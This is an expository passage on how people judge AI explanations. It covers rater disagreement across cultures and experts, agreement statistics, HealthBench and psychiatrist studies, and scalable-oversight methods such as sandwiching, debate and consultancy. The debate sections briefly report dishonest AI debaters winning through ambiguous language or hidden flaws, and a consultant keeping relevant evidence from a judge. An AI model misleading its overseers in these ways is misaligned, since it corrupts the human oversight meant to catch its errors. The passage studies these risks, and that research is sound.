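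The workshop participants also gave conflicting verdicts on a third of the images they saw, and the researchers left the most disputed features out of the rubrics. Some verdicts had little to do with accuracy. Braille notetakers can have a standard keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants preferred pictures of the braille keyboard because it better represented their culture. If a judge from the community rejects an image, someone has to ask whether it is inaccurate or just not how the community wants to be shown.

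### Health advice in three Indian languages

For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) consulted five Indian health organisations in 2025 about what people ask chatbots. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 health questions, and 23 native speakers rated three AI models' written answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy.

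The raters were confident judging clarity and relevance but found accuracy difficult to judge, even though the researchers had asked only for a general impression. They knew the language and the local context but lacked medical training. Hamna and colleagues recommend a separate rubric for experts to judge accuracy and safety.

A medical expert from elsewhere could make other mistakes. One questioner wrote that the older women at home wanted babies breastfed immediately after birth, but that hospital doctors prevented it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth, so an answer that simply told the family to follow the doctors could be poor advice. An expert might miss this by assuming that the doctors had evidence on their side and the women had only tradition.

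Ratings varied most in Malayalam, where the variance was about 1.5 times that in Hindi. Hamna and colleagues suggest that the language of the answers was more ambiguous or that the raters were less familiar with it. The models may also have written Malayalam less consistently, in which case the raters were right to give more varied scores.

Translation also caused problems. The researchers had native speakers translate 260 real questions from English chatbot logs into each language. One question was how to take "the shadow pill", probably Chhaya, a contraceptive pill that India's public health service distributes and whose name is Hindi for "shadow". A fluent translator who didn't know the brand could easily translate "shadow" literally into Kannada. The researchers left the translated questions out of the evaluation because many depended on earlier messages or on the names of medicines and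 government schemes. Similarly, a judge who sees only a translation of an AI's answer can't tell whether a strange phrase came from the AI or the translator.

The health organisations wanted answers to take account of a person's family and social situation, which fits Peters and Carman's prediction about externalist explanations. But they also reported differences within India. Community health workers preferred short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. One organisation favoured reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. These two organisations would judge an answer differently if it promised that a medicine will help when it only might, and nationality would not explain their disagreement.

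### What ratings from many countries measure

Developers who want judges from more countries can use large datasets of people's preferences between AI replies. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations between AI models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries for Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset. In a related survey of 15,000 people, they found that human preferences varied more than the replies of 21 AI models did.

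Both projects are better evidence about values than about factual explanations. The PRISM researchers asked participants to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Participants could also rate how factual the replies seemed, but there was no answer key. A low rating from someone in Kenya might mean that she had spotted an error that someone in France missed, or just that she disliked the reply. Almost all the conversations were in English, so differences between countries may partly reflect how well participants read English.

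Researchers could test whether judges in different countries disagree about accuracy by planting known errors in the same set of explanations, giving each group a careful version in its own language, and counting the errors each group catches. If Indian judges caught more errors about fasting but the groups did equally well on arithmetic, background knowledge would be the likely cause. If one group missed more errors of every kind, the researchers would have to check the translation first.

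## Why evaluators disagree and what the disagreement means

Someone who plants errors in an explanation knows what they are, but most AI explanations come with no such answer key. When two judges give different verdicts on the same explanation, an overseer has to find out why before deciding whom to believe, or whether either is wrong.

Suppose a library's AI recommends withdrawing an old cookbook and explains, "Nobody borrowed this book last year." One librarian says the explanation is accurate and another says it isn't. They could disagree for any of four reasons:

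| Source | What happened | Is there a right answer? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One librarian looked up the loans of a different edition. | Yes | Checking again |
| Missing information | The loan records for March have disappeared. One librarian assumes there were no loans that month, and the other doesn't. | Yes, but neither of them can know it | Finding the records, or allowing the answer "can't tell" |
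| Ambiguous wording or criteria | It is June, and the last loan was in March of the previous year. One librarian takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year, the other the past twelve months. | One for each meaning | Rewording the explanation or the instructions |
| Different standards | The AI also counted the torn cover against the book. One librarian accepts any explanation that says nothing false, while the other rejects one that leaves out a reason. | Only after someone chooses a standard | Choosing one openly, or reporting both verdicts |

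A judge can lack background knowledge as well as records. The nurse who accepted the false fridge report could see the flat temperature trace but didn't know what it meant. The question "Is this explanation accurate?" is also ambiguous. One librarian might check whether anyone borrowed the book, while the other checks whether the AI based its recommendation on loans, which is a question about faithfulness.

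The four sources closely follow a 2023 classification by Sandri and colleagues, which Xu and Jurgens (2026) summarise in *Beyond Consensus* as sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reached a similar list in *Data Annotation as Measurement* after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers. They add a fifth source, identity, for cases where the wrong kind of judge made the judgment, such as an AI filling in a survey of human preferences.

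Harvey and colleagues stress that each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. They cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the workers' labels and refused to pay for them. If the instructions were unclear, this is unfair, and the next group of workers will disagree just as much.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers usually begin by measuring how often judges agree. Suppose two judges read 100 explanations:

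| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each accepts 80% of the explanations, and two judges who did that at random would often agree too. Both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges filled:

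kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The low score here reflects a real problem, because both judges rejected only 10 of the 30 explanations that at least one of them rejected. An overseer who wants to catch bad explanations would learn little from the 70 that both accepted.

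Kappa also depends on the mix of explanations. If the judges had both accepted 40 explanations and both rejected another 40, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60. So kappa can be low partly because most of the explanations were good. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the explanations. The ICC has the same weakness, because if all the explanations are about equally good, even small differences between judges will make it low.

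Evaluators can also agree and all be wrong, as two nurses would be about the fridge. Teams can even raise agreement in ways that lose information they want. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team agreed more often when they labelled whole exchanges instead of sentences, but a remark that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once.

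### Telling the sources apart

The simplest way to detect slips is to ask the same judge again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a verdict as the combined result of the true answer, the difficulty of the item, the judge's lasting tendencies and momentary slips. A judge who twice marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" as false probably doesn't know the fact. A judge who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next has probably slipped.

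Researchers rarely check whether judges agree with themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported this. Xu and Jurgens report that the same researchers found people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. If two judges have identical views but each contradicts themselves a quarter of the time through random lapses, they will also disagree with each other a quarter of the time.

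Judges' reasons can also help. For a dataset called VariErr, four people decided whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and wrote down why. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. Two months after answering, each of them judged everyone's answers and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

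Chew and colleagues used these data to compare two definitions of a mistake. Mistakes depended mostly on the sentences when defined as departures from the group's consensus, but almost entirely on the annotator when defined as answers the same person later rejected. With only four annotators, one careless or self-critical person could account for much of the second result. But the comparison shows that researchers could attribute mistakes in the same labels to difficult questions or to unreliable people, depending on what they count as the right answer.

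Researchers can also ask judges to explain their disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), people who had labelled toxic online comments sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences, and cases where both answers were correct. They had initially given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid.

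### Disagreement as information

Researchers who collected several labels for an item long treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority's answer. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this in 2013 with CrowdTruth, an approach that keeps all the answers and treats a split as a sign that the item may be unclear. They found that disagreement reflected ambiguity in the sentences people were labelling, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One person may label Berlin a place and another an organisation, unless the instructions cover city names that stand for governments.

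In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only noise, which should fade as researchers collect more answers. They asked many people whether one sentence followed from another. The disagreements persisted when they added more people and when they varied how much context people saw, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain all of them.

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, contains verdicts from people of varied backgrounds on whether chatbot conversations were safe. Demographic characteristics partly predicted their disagreements, but group membership is a weak guide to any one person's verdict. *Who and What?* (2026) found that much of the variation in labels came from individuals' reactions to particular items rather than from the annotators' characteristics. Recruiting one judge from each group therefore wouldn't capture the full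 range of views.

Supporters of perspectivism keep evaluators' individual verdicts instead of reducing them to one. Methods such as jury learning use these verdicts to predict how a chosen panel would vote. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two answers can't both be right.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a majority vote can override the people who know most. If one engineer and four nurses had voted on the fridge report, the false explanation would have won four to one. This is a good reason to keep the engineer's verdict, but it doesn't show that the nurses' verdict was also right.

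A common objection to perspectivism is that it can excuse poor labelling, since a team that hired careless judges could describe their inconsistent labels as a diversity of perspectives. Fleisig and colleagues take this seriously, and expect that perspectivist methods will be little used unless researchers find ways to check quality without discarding dissent. One check is to include a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree, and another is to test whether judges give the same answer when they see an item twice. They also want researchers to state which disagreements are acceptable. For example, people might reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat".

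How much disagreement is acceptable depends on the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a scale from what anyone can observe to what depends on personal beliefs, and recommends resolving disagreement at the observable end and preserving it at the other. Judging accuracy can involve both a factual question, such as whether anyone borrowed the cookbook, and one that depends partly on perspective, such as whether an accurate explanation has to mention the torn cover.

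A factual question can become a question about values if judges think about the consequences of their answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Judges may likewise be less willing to call an explanation inaccurate if they know that the AI will be penalised for inaccuracy.

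### When researchers put low agreement down to expertise

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) treat low agreement among evaluators as a sign of expertise. They built a system that stores statistics about the parts of a neural network and answers plain-language questions about them. Beginners, intermediate users and experts rated its explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and faithfulness. Nine people rated explanations of a face-generating network, and nine rated explanations of an image classifier.

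The raters hardly agreed. The average ICC was 0.066 for the first network and 0.060 for the second, and a multi-rater kappa was slightly below zero for both. Beginners gave scores 0.41 points higher than experts for the first network and 0.65 points higher for the second. Chouman and colleagues conclude that the low agreement came from experts consistently applying stricter standards rather than from random disagreement.

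If they were right, experts should agree with other experts and beginners with other beginners. But the paper doesn't report how much the members of each group agreed. It does report that the experts' scores were more spread out, which could mean the experts disagreed with each other.

The gap between the groups is also too small to explain the disagreement. For the first network, two raters differed by one point 46% of the time and by two or more points 22% of the time. The average squared difference between them was therefore at least

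0.46 × 1² + 0.22 × 2² ≈ 1.3

If the groups were equal in size, the differences between their average scores (4.17, 4.11 and 3.76) would contribute about 0.07 of this, or at most 6%. The same calculation gives at most 12% for the second network. Correcting for each group's strictness would barely change the ICCs.

Chouman and colleagues also point out that two raters were within one point of each other 78% of the time for the first network and 76% for the second, which they call strong practical agreement. But most scores were high, so raters could easily agree this often by chance. If raters ignored the explanations and picked 5 or 4 with a probability of 35% each, 3 with 25% and 2 with 5%, their average score would be 4.0, close to the real averages, and any two of them would be within a point of each other 76% of the time.

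The beginners in this study were more generous than the experts, but the data don't show that expertise caused the low agreement. The explanations may have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank, or raters may have understood words such as "trustworthiness" differently.

### How 186 physicians judged AI replies

HealthBench, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2025, allows a much larger test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation about health and an AI's reply, then decided whether the reply met a particular criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one of 34 criteria applied to one reply. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

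By the method above, their raw agreement of about 0.78 and chance agreement of about 0.65 give a kappa of roughly 0.37, almost the same as for the two judges in the example. Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each source:

| Source | Share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they were applying | 15.8% |
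| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than the rest. The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between cases on which they agreed. One reply may clearly meet a criterion and another clearly fail it, and the analysis places most of that difference under "everything else". A rough calculation separates disagreement from these differences. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, which is 60% of the total variance of 0.18. The remaining 40% reflects differences between cases on which physicians agreed, and the criterion explains only 16 of those 40 points. The other 24 points are part of the 81.8%, so over a quarter of that figure isn't disagreement.

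The rest of the disagreement combines slips with physicians' individual reactions to particular cases, and the data can't separate the two. Physicians may react differently because, for instance, one has seen a drug's side effects and another hasn't. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't estimate the slips because no physician judged the same case twice. Slips could be common, since in a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

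They did find one cause that HealthBench's designers could address. For some of the conversations, other physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain, and why:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Evaluators disagreed 28% of the time when something was missing or ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01), although the data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in disagreement to a modest increase.

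This makes sense if physicians can agree that a medical question is open. When nobody knows whether a supplement prevents migraines, two physicians can approve a reply that says the answer is unknown. But if the patient hasn't mentioned that she is pregnant, one physician may imagine a reader for whom the advice is safe, while the other imagines a reader for whom it isn't.

The analysis puts missing context and ambiguous phrasing in one category, so the result doesn't show which matters more. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the criterion, and some of the gap may arise because physicians had to answer harder questions about those conversations. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

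### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied fewer experts in more detail. They wrote messages from imaginary people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written which reply, rated each one from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

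Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits) and 0.295 for active listening, the highest. It was 0.204 for correctness, the quality closest to accuracy. The rubric defined correctness as a match with clinical evidence, professional experience, common sense and verifiable facts, so psychiatrists who weighted these criteria differently could reach different scores without making a mistake.

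Evaluators disagreed slightly more about replies to people with hallucinations than about replies on suicide or self-harm, which Jafari and colleagues emphasise as the topics with the most disagreement. On average, ratings were 0.602 points from their mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

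In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C thought that advice suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another, and that an AI that knows so little about its users must state its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects these clinical philosophies and that further training would not resolve it.

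Their best evidence is the ratings for boundaries. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave high scores only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

This disagreement reflects a difference in standards, but the rubric probably contributed to it. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement", which supports C's reading. A score of 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and also strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that had no disclaimer but only recommended seeing a doctor didn't fit either description. With a clearer rubric, both psychiatrists could have known how to score it, even if they still disagreed about whether chatbots should carry disclaimers.

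It is also doubtful that C was consistently strict. The paper interprets C's average scores of 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood of harm as a sign that C saw the most danger in the replies. But the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm for severity and no harmful content for likelihood, so by that definition C considered the replies safer than the other two evaluators did.

The interviews may not show what determined the scores. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals and later described their criteria. The researchers adjusted a small AI model to imitate each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about that person's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The model may have used the criteria badly, or the experts may not have scored the way they said they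 did. Similarly, the psychiatrists may have found principled reasons for their scores only when someone asked.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. That figure measures only differences in overall strictness, so it need not conflict with the psychiatrists' results, where scores depended heavily on who was rating. Suppose one physician accepts every cautious reply and rejects every direct one, and another does the opposite. If half the replies are cautious, each physician accepts half of all replies. Their identities would explain none of the variation, even though they disagree about every reply.

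HealthBench also contains some evidence of this kind of difference. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, this variation accounted for about half of the 15.8% they had attributed to the criterion. Physicians may therefore differ more in how they apply particular criteria, as A and C did with boundaries, than in overall strictness.

Overall agreement also differed less between the two studies than the headlines suggest. The kappa of about 0.37 for HealthBench isn't far above the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.269, and the two measures are nearly the same for yes-or-no verdicts. Some of the remaining gap may come from the task, since deciding whether a reply meets one criterion leaves less room for interpretation than scoring its empathy from 1 to 5. With only three psychiatrists, one who rates unusually has a large effect, and neither study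 can show how much three other psychiatrists would disagree.

Both studies suggest that missing information is one cause of disagreement. Psychiatrist B said that raters had to imagine who would receive a reply, and that two raters might imagine different people. Adding details about the patient could therefore reduce disagreement in both settings, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must disclose that it is a chatbot.

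The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody in either study judged the same reply twice, so we can't tell slips from lasting differences. HealthBench also had exactly two physicians judge 94% of its cases, so there was no majority when they disagreed. If ten physicians had judged each case, a nine-to-one split would often suggest that one had slipped or knew something the others didn't. An even split would more likely mean that the case was unclear or that the physicians were applying different standards. Asking the same ten again a few weeks later, and asking for their reasons, would help distinguish these explanations.

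## Choosing experts, trained lay judges or the people affected

Suppose an insurer's AI rejects a farmer's claim for hail damage and explains, "A satellite image shows that the barley was already dead before the storm on 12 July." An agronomist would know that barley turns dry and yellow as it ripens, so a healthy crop in July can look dead from space. A lay judge trained to check evidence might ask for the image and find that the satellite took it on 15 July, after the storm. The farmer might see that the image shows his neighbour's field.

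Any of these discoveries would undermine the explanation, but few oversight schemes can have all three kinds of judge review every case. Whoever runs a scheme therefore has to decide which kind to rely on, and for what.

### Experts

The argument for using experts is that they catch errors nobody else would think to look for. For example, a lay judge has no reason to doubt that a yellow field is dead. This argument works only if someone has expertise that covers the question and what experts believe is true.

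Both assumptions can fail. As tasks get harder, experts specialise more narrowly, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out. A cardiologist may not know why a patient is breathless but can still rule out heart failure. The paper uses such partial verdicts to estimate how often an AI is right. In a simple version, each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that answers wrongly will then pick the ruled-out answer a third of the time, so

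accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of questions on which the AI picks the ruled-out answer)

If that share is 10%, the AI is right 70% of the time, even though no expert has named a correct answer. In practice, experts rule out whichever option their field covers rather than a random one, and this could bias the estimate.

Experts can also share a mistake. In 1980, most specialists believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A panel of these specialists would have rejected the accurate explanation, that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Professional experience doesn't remove ordinary biases either. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments in which magistrates as well as jurors showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

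An overseer can reduce these risks by recruiting experts from rival schools of thought and letting them answer "outside my field", but this makes experts, who are already scarce, even harder to find. Even the best experts' approval doesn't show that the farmer can understand the explanation, because people who know a subject are poor at predicting what others will understand.

### Sandwiching

Some AI work may be too hard for any expert to judge, so researchers can't directly test an oversight method on it. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on questions that experts can already answer. Non-experts answer them using the AI, without help from the experts, whose answers are used only for scoring. This is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. For instance, people without legal training could judge an AI's explanations of contract clauses, and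 lawyers could then mark their verdicts. A method that brings non-experts close to the experts' answers might also work where no expert exists.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that people working with a model answered more questions correctly than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Their less encouraging explanation for the earlier result is that much of the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

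This strategy can beat the model without any skill at checking it. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, and the model gets 70% right whether or not she knows them. Together they score

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76

or six points more than the model alone. If the model gets 95% right, the same person adds only one point. A sandwiching experiment therefore has to use questions that non-experts really don't know, and compare them with someone who simply accepts every answer.

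Even a well-designed experiment tests today's systems on questions with known answers. A future AI might mislead people in ways that no current model does, and any mistake the experts share would end up in the answer key.

### Finding and training good lay judges

An overseer who can't find enough experts could look for people who weigh arguments well in any subject. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compared such people to the "superforecasters" identified by Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for at least a year. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. The idea depends on three questions they raised: whether one can identify good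 judges, whether their skill carries over to other subjects, and whether people can learn it.

Standard reasoning tests don't seem to identify good judges. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four such tests and had them judge answers with a model's help. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25), more weakly with skill at syllogisms (0.15), and not detectably with the other two tests. But each person judged only four questions, so luck affected their scores a good deal, and the true correlations may be stronger.

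Good verdicts may be easier to identify than good judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had read arguments for both sides were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could send the less confident verdicts for a second opinion without knowing the right answers.

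There is less evidence on the other two questions. Irving and Askell stress that skill at judging arguments differs from knowledge, so it could carry over to new subjects even where knowledge doesn't. To test this, the same people would have to judge many questions in several fields. Recchia and colleagues asked each person only one question in each of four fields. They also taught everyone strategies for questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts first, but had no untaught group to compare them with. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

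*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that selecting and training judges can help but probably won't be enough, because human judgement has basic limits. In the post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving warns that people who rarely err on ordinary questions may often err on the ones that skilled AI debaters lead them to. A high score on an ordinary exam wouldn't rule this out. When a commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers, the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of the answers, which again requires experts.

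### Debate and consultancy

Lay judges may do better if an AI points out what to check. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. One might argue that the barley was dead before the storm, and the other that it was alive. The second AI would have a reason to mention the date of the image, which the judge might never have asked about. Supporters hope honest debaters will usually win, because they think it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

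Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles questioning a chatbot about its answer, except that chatbots don't usually argue for answers someone else assigned.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, making a biased judge who is open to correction more accurate and a judge who welcomes misleading evidence less accurate. They also tried a few debates between people and found that an honest debater can lose because of a simple misunderstanding. In one debate, on computational complexity, a lay judge chose the liar because she had misread the question, and the honest debater never found out what she was thinking. They let a judge ask questions in the next debate.

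Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. But Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate led judges to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy. The debaters were people who could read a story that the judge couldn't, and they could show the judge quotations from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge.

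*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the set-up with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

These results are encouraging for cases in which the judge lacks a document, because a judge needs no special skill to see that a genuine quotation supports one side. But an agronomist's knowledge is harder to quote, so if one AI says that ripe barley looks dead from space and the other denies it, the judge still has to decide whom to believe.

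Debaters can also win by confusing people. *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research questions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's 2020 human debates could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In practice, a judge usually sees the AI's answer before deciding and may expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested how this affects people's judgement by telling participants that a model was right most of the time, then letting them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

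Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. Those are the cases an overseer needs to catch, though the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of an old GPT model. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

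Two further experiments divided judges by their prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues asked about less familiar science. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic passenger planes had never existed might read a debate about why the United States restricted supersonic flights in the 1970s. The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the AIs.

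| Study and judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman: sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro: correct belief about the topic | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro: mistaken belief about the topic | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally, raising accuracy by about seven points. They emphasise its advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and only 4.7 among sceptics. These advantages differed because a single consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Sceptics may have been harder to persuade: when a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, they kept that answer 61% of the time, compared with 40% for mainstream judges. The paper reports a p-value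 of 0.2 for the 4.7 points in one place and one below 0.01 in another, so it is unclear whether debate was really better than consultancy for sceptics.

In the consultancies, judges whose first answer was wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the AI consultant argued against that answer, and 19% of the time when the consultant supported it.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised overall accuracy from 41% to 58%. Of 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. Judges with a mistaken belief about the topic appeared to gain most, but they had more room to improve, and the change within that group was not statistically significant. Their accuracy also remained below the 50% expected from random guessing.

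The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. After hearing the AIs, 57.6% of the debate judges were right, compared with 48.75% of the 80 consultancy judges. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92 + 0.4875 × 0.5125 / 80) ≈ 0.076

The gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The debate group had also started about ten points lower, and no group answered twice without hearing arguments, so some of the debate group's improvement might have happened anyway. The clearest difference was in confidence. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

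None of these judges had the kind of training Irving and Askell suggested. The experiments show how ordinary people judge AI arguments, and superjudges might do better. The experiments also suggest asking judges what they believe about the subject before they start, so that an overseer could avoid a set of judges who all share one mistaken belief.

### When the judge is a weaker AI

Several recent debate experiments used AI models as judges, and their results may not apply to people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

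In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution or agreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. If human judges behave similarly, a single good critique might be enough for them, but five combinations are few and nobody has tested this on people.

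In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI advisers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and changed their minds if persuaded. Weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. But the method assumes that the advisers reason honestly, and an overseer who already knew they did would have much less need of a judge.

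### The people affected

The farmer has the most to lose if the explanation is wrong, and knows things about his own case that no agronomist does. Similarly, a person refused credit may recognise that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. There is also a moral argument that people harmed by a decision are owed reasons they can understand, even if their reading doesn't help anyone find errors.

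People affected by an AI's decision can check its explanation only if they can recognise a false account of their own case, and often they can't. A farmer whose insurance claim was rejected may not know how the insurer's software reads satellite images. He may also reject an accurate explanation because he needs the money. He sees only his own case, so he couldn't tell whether the AI rejects claims from small farms more often than claims from large ones with the same damage. An adviser from a farmers' union could help him with the technical points and compare his case with others.

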